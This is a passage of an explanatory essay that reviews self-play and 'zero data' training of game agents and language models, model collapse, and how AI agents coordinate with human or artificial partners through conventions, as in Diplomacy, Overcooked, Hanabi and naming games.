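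*A*, *B*, *C* and the exponents are constants that depend on the kind of data. Self-play can increase *Du* but leaves *Dc* unchanged. As an invented example, suppose *E* is 1, the size term is 0.3, and the contingent-information term stays at 2. If *C* is 2 and γ is 0.5, the universal term is 2 divided by the square root of *Du*.

| *Du* | Universal term | Total error *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
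| 4 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

No amount of further self-play would bring the error below 3.3. Training on human text could, because it would also increase *Dc*. If that reduced the contingent term to 0.2, the error in the last row would be 1.7.

The proposed formula fits the results, but nobody has measured *Dc* and *Du* separately. It predicts a power law only if one assumes that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that learning universal structure may be an important part of what ordinary models gain from more data.

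They also state two limits. All their models had fewer than 25 million weights, less than a thousandth of the 32 billion in the largest Olmo 3 model, so nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes. And a model cannot acquire contingent information through self-play, because that information has to come from contact with the world it describes. The model can pick up a few facts from a long enough prompt, but only if someone includes them in it.

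A solicitor's letter depends heavily on contingent information, from the spelling of words to what "without prejudice" means to a court. No system could work out what English and Spanish words mean from universal structure alone, so the strong claim about origin seems at least partly true for an ability like translating such a letter. But showing that a system needs contingent information doesn't by itself show that it needs a human practice, because contingent information isn't always social. The order of the bases in human DNA is also contingent, and a sequencing machine can read it without any information about human customs.

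### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took the result as a sign that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. Marcus replies in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the slate was far from blank. Programmers gave the system the rules and the layout of the board. They also built in tree search and a network design that recognises the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. Training also used the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. AlphaZero's programmers left this out for chess, where it doesn't hold, and they needed human knowledge of the game to make that choice.

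Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Marcus also points to an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from pixels, without built-in rules or search. He suspects that it would have failed at Go, though he had no results to show this. MuZero later weakened part of his case by learning for itself how the board games work, but it still relied on tree search.

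Marcus is mainly arguing about innateness, that is, how much a system needs before it starts to learn. Needing a lot built in is different from needing a society, since a newborn ibex has plenty built in and evolution put it there. But people did the building for these programs. In the work on games and in the zero-data experiment, they supplied:

- the game and a way of scoring it
- the instruction set for the generator's programs
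- the architecture of the networks and, for games, the search
- the reward for the generator, which Cowsik and colleagues chose after trying several
- settings such as the learning rate, which they tuned by checking the error on natural text and DNA.

One way to decide whether a contribution makes an ability socially dependent in its origin is to ask whether it carries information about how people exercise that ability. A record of professional Go games does, but the rules of Go don't, because they define winning without showing how to win. The rules still set the standard for good play, and people had to adapt the usual way of ending and scoring a game for the machine. Human players normally agree when a game is over and which stones are lost, but a program can't rely on an opponent's agreement in the middle of a search. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a formal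 scoring system that gives a result for any final position, though they used Chinese rules for its matches.

The architecture and the search also pass on little or nothing about how people play. Both came out of decades of shared research, so they are products of cumulative culture, but that doesn't by itself make what the system learns depend on a social practice. A telescope is a product of cumulative culture too, and the moons of Jupiter that an astronomer sees through it don't depend on a social practice.

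The instruction set is a less clear case. It has eight basic instructions, to which Cowsik and colleagues added ten shorthands for common operations, many of them taken from programs that people write. The generator's Fibonacci program uses a shorthand that adds the number in a cell to each of the next two cells. Repeating it along a row of cells produces the Fibonacci sequence, because each cell receives the sum of the two before it. So the instruction set does include a little of what human programmers have found useful. This can't explain the whole result, because the programs drawn at random could use the same shorthands and never produced the sequence.

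The choice of reward had a large effect. When Cowsik and colleagues rewarded programs for how much the learner's error on them actually fell, the small model's error on text was 7.40 bits per byte instead of 5.34. Without a trained generator it was 7.75. Tuning the settings on text and DNA also let some information about natural data into the experiment, as they acknowledge, but only a little. Picking the best of 100 settings conveys less than seven bits, which is less than one letter takes up in a text file. A few bits can still matter if they determine whether training works at all. But they are too few to convey how English is spelled, and a program could choose the settings, as an automatic procedure did for AlphaGo Zero's search.

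Apart from the rules of the game and the shorthands, these contributions look like the work of building an experiment. They make the weak claim about origin true because people and their tools were involved, but they give little support to the view that the systems' abilities came from how humans exercise them.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and colleagues had suggested that human data may limit how well systems that learn from it can perform. Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised this argument in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that in fields such as mathematics and programming, developers have already used most of the good human data, and that imitation can't lead to discoveries that people haven't made. They want systems to learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods and observing the results.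 Rewards would come from measurable outcomes, such as a student's exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an action looked sensible.

Go supports the argument well, because AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after three days of such learning. There is much less evidence beyond games. Cowsik and colleagues cite the essay and present their experiment as a first step towards training that needs only computing power, but their models are tiny. Most other self-play with language models starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned from human text.

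Silver and Sutton's proposal has an advantage over training with zero data, since a system that acts in the world can collect contingent information. With a thermometer and enough time, it could learn the local climate without reading about it. But someone still has to decide which outcomes to reward, and Silver and Sutton expect users to guide that choice. Some contingent facts are also about what people do, such as which side of the road they drive on, and a system could learn these only from people or from the records and traces they leave.

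## Models that make their own training problems

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. Several newer methods borrow the "zero" from its name but start from a language model already pretrained on a human corpus. *LongZero* (2026) explains in its survey of this work that the model proposes its own questions for reinforcement learning, replacing those that people would otherwise supply. "Zero data" therefore means that people supply no new problems for this stage of training.

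These methods can show whether a model that has already learned from human text needs more of it to keep improving, but not whether a system needs human text to begin with.

### Python puzzles and majority votes

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to set programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and double every number, which turns 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits the inputs and outputs it sees. Training repeats four steps:

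1. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and proposes one that differs from them.
2. Python runs the program. If it works, its output completes the puzzle and supplies the answer key.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for setting puzzles of a useful difficulty.

The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

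This training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights by 10.9 points on mathematics tests, although all the training puzzles were about programs. A related model pretrained on more code gained 15.2 points. Among the code-trained models, the overall gain rose with size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The method was the same each time, so the gain depended partly on the model's size and pretraining.

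R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, does not use Python. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each of them several times. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) explain in *J-Zero* that the most common answer then counts as correct. The Challenger gets the most reward when exactly half of the answers match the most common one, and it loses reward for repeating itself.

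The majority answer can be wrong. If five answers out of ten are 12, three are 14 and two are 9, the Solver learns to answer 12 even if the right answer is 14. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that the accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys fell from 79% to 63% during training, and that R-Zero's performance declined after three or four rounds.

### Adding a judge

Majority voting doesn't work for drafting a solicitor's letter, because no two good drafts are identical. Chu and colleagues therefore add a third model, the Judge, which scores the Solver's responses. The Challenger learns to write tasks that the Solver scores badly on, and the Solver learns to score well on them. The Judge then trains on pairs of responses in which the better one is labelled.

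Chu and colleagues avoid having the Judge supply its own labels by assuming that some responses are better because of how the models produced them. They prefer the Solver's response to the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. They also prefer a response that the models assembled from answers to subtasks over one that the Solver wrote in one go.

Chu and colleagues checked these labels against the judgements of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Its judgements matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver in the first round and about 66% later, when the tasks had become harder. For labels that favoured assembled responses, the match rose from only 21.1% at first to between 70% and 80% eventually. Most of the early labels favouring assembled responses were therefore probably wrong.

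Even so, J-Zero worked better than R-Zero. The table shows average scores for a base model with 4 billion weights.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, Judge kept fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026) peaked after two. In G-Zero, the Challenger writes hints and the Solver learns from comparing its responses.

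But Chu and colleagues started J-Zero's Judge from an existing reward model, which its developers had trained on a curated collection of preferences. Information about which responses people prefer therefore entered the training, even though the method has "zero data" in its name. When the Judge was never updated, the model still made 60% of the gain on open-ended tasks and over 80% of the gain on checkable ones. Updating the Judge mainly helped the model keep improving.

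### A problem-setter that can read

In R-Zero, the Challenger and Solver begin with the same knowledge, so the Challenger can't ask about anything that the Solver couldn't also have learned. Liu and colleagues tried to fix this with SPICE, which gives the Challenger a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. The Challenger writes a question with an answer taken from the passage, and the Solver, which they call the Reasoner, has to answer without seeing the document.

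One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The moon was 374,000 km away, and the task was to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it is about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km. The passage contained that distance, so the Challenger had a reliable answer to a question that no human had written.

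On Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the same eleven tests:

| Training | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 3.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 4.9 |
| Questions from a fixed larger model | 43.0 | 7.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 9.1 |

The methods without documents gained about half as much as SPICE, which is still a sizeable improvement. Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves on a different set of tests and found a similar gain of 4.7 points.

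The methods in the table also differ in how they reward the Challenger. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and *v* = *s*(1 − *s*), the reward in SPICE is

reward = *e*^(−(*v* − 0.25)²/0.02)

SPICE's reward equals 1 when half the attempts succeed and falls to 0.37 when only one in eight does, while Absolute Zero's rises from 0.5 to 0.875. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but switched to Absolute Zero's reward, the average score fell from 50.6 to 48.2 on mathematics and from 35.0 to 30.8 on general questions. So some of SPICE's lead over Absolute Zero came from choosing problems of more suitable difficulty.

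Removing the documents from SPICE itself is a fairer test of what they add. The model scored 40.7 without them and 43.9 with them. By this comparison, a little over a third of the improvement depended on the documents.

Liu and colleagues also report gains for three other models, but those results need independent replication. In 16 of the 33 entries for these models, SPICE's score exactly matches the best score among the other methods and the untrained model. The same is true of 3 of the 11 entries for Qwen3-4B-Base. Ties are unsurprising on short tests, but some of these ties are on a large test covering 285 disciplines and in several averages over 32 runs, where separately trained models would rarely score the same. The table may contain copying errors.

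### New abilities or more reliable ones

All of these methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts the model has already made. If that only makes existing abilities more reliable, then what a model can do after training still comes from its corpus, even if the model made its own training problems.

Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

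| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better than the base model with one attempt, but the base model is ahead with a hundred, because training has eliminated the rare successes the base model had on the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from two families, Qwen and Llama, with versions trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On mathematics tests, the trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its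 trained version did.

Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning came from their base models. They found that distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's worked solutions, is an exception because it can teach the model to solve new problems.

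Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why hard problems may teach a model nothing. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares every attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

A small constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attempts give no indication of what to change. Self-play at Go doesn't have this difficulty, because one side wins even when both play badly.

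### The 2026 results

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) argue that the conclusion is different when a model can use tools. They gave a model with 7 billion weights a search tool and asked it questions such as the nationality of a film's director. This takes more than one search, because the model has to find out who the director is before it can search for her nationality.

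At the first attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, with 36% correct against 34% after reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model gained on the base model and overtook it with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. A version trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73.

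The difference between 77 and 81 is small. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Zhai and colleagues describe the training as shifting probability among strategies that the base model already had. The trained model searched in much the same way but made better use of what it found.

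Cai and colleagues report a larger effect. They found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, then trained the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher model before reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds with each of five models. Of 538 test problems that the base models had missed in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

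The teacher gave only 20 to 43 worked solutions per round, but they matter for explaining where the new ability came from. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) applies a similar method to a model with only 0.5 billion weights, and also uses solutions from a stronger model. The smaller model's first-attempt score on a selection of mathematics problems rose from 24.7% to 40.7%. In both cases, the model being trained received new reasoning from a stronger model, which had itself learned from human text. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

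Some of Cai and colleagues' figures are also hard to interpret. A DeepSeek model designed for long reasoning solved 15.2% of one set of problems on its first attempt, while an older general model solved 49.8%. If the test cut off long answers, a model could appear more capable just by learning to write shorter ones. For the older model, the reported scores imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. Ordinary reinforcement learning also had mixed effects. On one competition, it raised another model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a better result than the curriculum produced.

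Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts even a useless model would produce a correct proof. If a capability is something a system can do reliably, then a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts lacks the capability, and training that raises the rate to one in two gives the model that capability. But the reasoning the model uses may still come from the corpus, so reinforcement learning can produce a new capability that still depends on human text for its origin.

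### Training on generated text over generations

A more general worry is that models will get worse if they learn from the output of other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Rare material disappeared early, and later models increasingly produced repetitive nonsense.

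A simple example shows why rare material is at risk. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a village's old name, and a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them will. If each generation of models learns only from the one before, the name has about an 84% chance of being lost within ten generations. No later model can recover it, because the name is contingent information.

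Keeping the original documents in the training data prevents model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models collapsed when generated data replaced the old data in each generation, but not when it was added to the original data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Adding to the data keeps the error within about 1.64 times its original value, because successive generations add only 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the original error. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Developers now routinely mix human and generated text, as with Olmo 3.

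The self-play results are more recent evidence about training without added human text. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models without external grounding "inevitably plateau or collapse". R-Zero fits this description, since its answer keys became less accurate as it trained. J-Zero improved for ten rounds, which is evidence against "inevitably", though ten rounds is a short run and its Judge began with information about preferences. Both methods differ from the 2024 experiments because they select among a model's outputs instead of training on all of them. Selection can improve a model if it keeps the better answers, but selecting with a bad answer key makes mistakes more common.

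### Human material or any outside check

Absolute Zero is the best evidence that a pretrained model can improve without further human text. Python is a human-made artefact, but like the rules of Go, it determines which answers are correct without showing how people find them. It also checks answers from outside the model, so it can expose mistakes that the model makes consistently. A proof checker could do the same for mathematics. R-Zero judges answers only by whether the model agrees with itself, and its answer keys became less accurate, which suggests that this method is unreliable without an outside check.

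However, Python can't check who directed a film. *Dr. Zero* (2026) observes that methods without data often do poorly on questions about the world because they lack varied data and tools. It adds a search engine, so training again uses documents written by people, even though nobody writes the training questions.

SPICE uses documents both to check answers and as material for questions. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the second role matters too. The model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general questions when trained with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 when trained with only general documents. The subject of the documents clearly affected what the model learned, although the cause could be practice on different kinds of question rather than new facts.

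Using the larger question-setter, which read no documents during training, also gave most of the gain that SPICE did. So the Solver can get useful questions without drawing them from human documents, at least when a stronger model is available. But that model had also learned from human text, so this comparison can't show whether the Solver needs human material specifically or just information it lacks. Instruments could in principle supply such information about nature.

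Checking a solicitor's letter requires information about people. A Judge can be entirely separate from the Solver and still reward letters that no lawyer would send. Training a model to write good letters requires a Judge that gives higher scores to the drafts lawyers would accept, and the Judge can learn which drafts those are only from lawyers or from records of what they have accepted.

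## Tasks where success means fitting in with people

Whether a lawyer accepts a letter depends partly on conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting, such as driving on the left, and it works because others act the same way. A system that has to cooperate with people needs to know which conventions they follow, and may not learn this by practising with itself.

### Winning and matching

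In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a woman plays rock-paper-scissors for a point a game and chooses each option at random a third of the time. If her opponent always plays rock, she wins a third of the games with paper, loses a third with scissors and draws the rest, so she breaks even on average. The same is true whatever strategy he uses, so she can avoid losing on average without knowing anything about his habits.

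In game theory, two players are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. In a balanced game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This helps explain why AlphaGo Zero could beat people without knowing how they play.

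*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooperative game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers without communicating, and score a point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together might settle on the fourth lever and match every time, while another pair might settle on the ninth. If every lever is equally likely to become a pair's choice, a player matches someone from another pair only one time in ten, which is no better than choosing at random.

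More self-play wouldn't help, because all ten solutions are equally good. The players don't know which lever the stranger's group uses. That information amounts to only about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10), but nobody can work it out from the rules. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that language is the clearest case. Agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not invent English.

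### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. The support has to match the attack exactly, so two allies with different plans may both fail. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk to each other. The game is zero-sum overall, but two players can both gain at a third's expense, so the guarantee for two-player games doesn't apply.

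If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no data from human games. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is strictly zero-sum. Over 26 games against top players of that version, DORA averaged 78% after an adjustment for luck.

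In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that looks one turn ahead, using networks trained on human games. The "human start" agent began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, still using its original human-trained network to suggest moves during training. The table gives the lone agent's average score as a percentage.

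| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORA agents |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | | 1.1 |
| DORA | 11.0 | |
| DORA, from a separate training run | | 3.2 |
| Human start | 36.3 | 3.2 |

DORA got somewhat less than an equal share among SearchBots, while SearchBot got almost nothing among DORA agents. So DORA plays well, but mainly among copies of itself. It can still outplay weaker human-like partners, scoring 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, which was trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). The two DORA runs are even better evidence that self-play settles on arbitrary conventions. They used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

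For their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues changed what self-play rewards. Each simulated player tries to score well but pays a penalty for departing from the choices of a network that imitates people. A number λ sets the size of the penalty. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the calculation proceeds, the probability of choosing an order is proportional to

*p* × *e*^(*Q*/λ)

where *p* is the probability that the imitation network gives the order and *Q* is its expected score. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B has an expected score of 0.25 against 0.20 for A. With λ = 0.1, the player still chooses A about 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. During training, Diplodocus assumes that the value of λ varies from player to player. It mostly chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so it expects others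 to play roughly as people do and looks for a strong reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one anonymous agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%, so DORA was a mediocre partner for people. The margins of error were about 4 points for Diplodocus and 3 for DORA, small enough to separate the two agents but too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

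Starting from human play was not enough by itself. In games among many different programs, an agent that started with networks trained on human play and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15% on average, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The self-play agent had drifted away from human play during training.

In the full game, players negotiate in writing between turns. Meta's Cicero (*Science*, 2022) combined this kind of planning with a language model fine-tuned on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

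### Overcooked

But research on a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked suggests that an AI can learn to be a good partner for people without records of human play. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in pots and serve the soup. They score as a team and can easily get in each other's way.

Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a simple model to mimic people's play and then trained an agent to work with that model. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but much worse than this agent when paired with the human model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. Carroll and colleagues thought the agent trained with the human model did better because it adapted to what its partner was doing.

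Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, produced this kind of adaptation without using recordings of people playing. They trained agents by self-play and saved copies of each at different stages of training, which gave them partners with different habits and levels of skill. Then they trained a new agent to work well with all these partners. When paired with unfamiliar people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred working with it.

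One explanation is that there are a limited number of sensible ways to share a small kitchen, so a varied enough set of artificial partners will include something close to what people do. The agent can also see everything its partner does and respond. But the method can fail when people want something that no self-play agent would choose. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which spoiled the soup.

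Researchers can also train an agent with partners designed to follow different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained this way scored above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game. Players learn about their own cards from a limited supply of hints about colour or number, so it helps if a hint can convey more than its literal meaning.

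Self-play agents make heavy use of this. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that one agent might hint "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card. A partner who doesn't know the code may play a blue card and lose.

Hu and colleagues designed "other-play" to prevent such codes. During training, the two players see the same game with the colours relabelled at random, so one player's blue may be the other's red. The relabelling, one of 120 possible, changes from game to game. If "blue" comes to mean "play the leftmost card", the code fails when the partner receives the hint as "red". Training therefore favours strategies that score well on average over all the relabellings. Numbers stay the same, because a 1 has to be played before a 2 and swapping them would change the game. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination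 in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to hint a card's number to show that it is safe to play.

The lever game shows how this lowers scores. Two players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who each choose one of the nine at random match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. Other-play chooses the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both players can identify without a convention, and they score 0.9 every time. Self-play would never choose that lever. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners. In preliminary tests, they also scored higher when paired with people.

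However, serious Hanabi players use conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that methods designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who rely on them. A player who avoids all conventions is reliable among others who do the same, but won't understand a human team that uses them.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a public test of this problem. They collected 147,621 games from a website whose players share a large set of strategies called the H-group conventions. They then trained artificial partners to play like people, first by imitating these games and then through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Entrants get only 3,079 human games to train an agent, which then plays 1,000 games with the artificial partners. The best self-play methods average 24.61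 with copies of themselves, but the researchers report that existing methods, including an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, have significant difficulty playing with human-like partners.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) suggests that avoiding arbitrary conventions isn't enough, because when several options remain equivalent, players need another way to settle on one. It proposes shared attention, so that players coordinate on what they are both looking at.

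### Language models with unfamiliar partners

A language model has read about many human conventions, which might make it a better partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with very simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees the pair a net 5 points. If Bob doesn't know what the light means and guesses, they average 0 points.

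Most of the models tested took the risk of using the light. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice of code was arbitrary but still chose light to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was for light to mean dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, usually removed the wall. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

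Hayler and colleagues also told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of what was natural could then have scored 10 every time. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%. In the rest, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

Human conventions did help when only one applied. In another game, agents succeeded by independently using alphabetical order to pair A with 1 and C with 2. But with the cat and the dog, some agents put "on" before "off" alphabetically, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1. The alphabetical order of the animals also changes in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*. A corpus can supply many conventions without showing which one a particular partner will use.

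A short text in both agents' prompts telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions led them to remove the wall consistently. In other games, the text made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option when they could have formed a convention as they played.

### Conventions that machines form among themselves

Language models can form a convention if they play a coordination game repeatedly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a "naming game". The agents in each group were copies of one model. In each interaction, two random members of the group each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but didn't mention the group.

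The experiment used four models, three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the whole group came to use one letter, and this happened by the fifteenth round for all but the oldest model. Groups of up to 200 also agreed on a letter, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at first. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running Llama 3.1 began with M 50.8% of the time. After failing first with M and then with Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After failing first with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this gradually pushed groups towards M.

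Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents that always used the losing letter were needed to convert a group that had already agreed. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In comparable experiments with people, the share was about 25%.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have been reproducing what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg think that convincing evidence would need a completely new kind of game or strict control over the training data.

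In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that when they asked the models how many players there were, every answer was two. Agents that believed this and always kept their first successful letter would prevent a larger group from agreeing, because different pairs begin with different letters. Knowing that such games converge also wouldn't explain why a few committed agents can overturn a settled choice, or why the favoured letter differs between models.

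Both sides may be partly right. Nothing in the corpus specified that the group should settle on M, so that convention was new. But repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure are sensible strategies that the models could have learned from human text. A model like talkie might help separate these possibilities, since its corpus ends before game theorists began writing about coordination games, though it contains many examples of people agreeing on things.

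Agents can form a convention without human text. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared their results with a mathematical model of very simple agents that remember names and keep those that work, and these agents also reach agreement. Self-play agents in Hanabi invent their codes without learning from any text.

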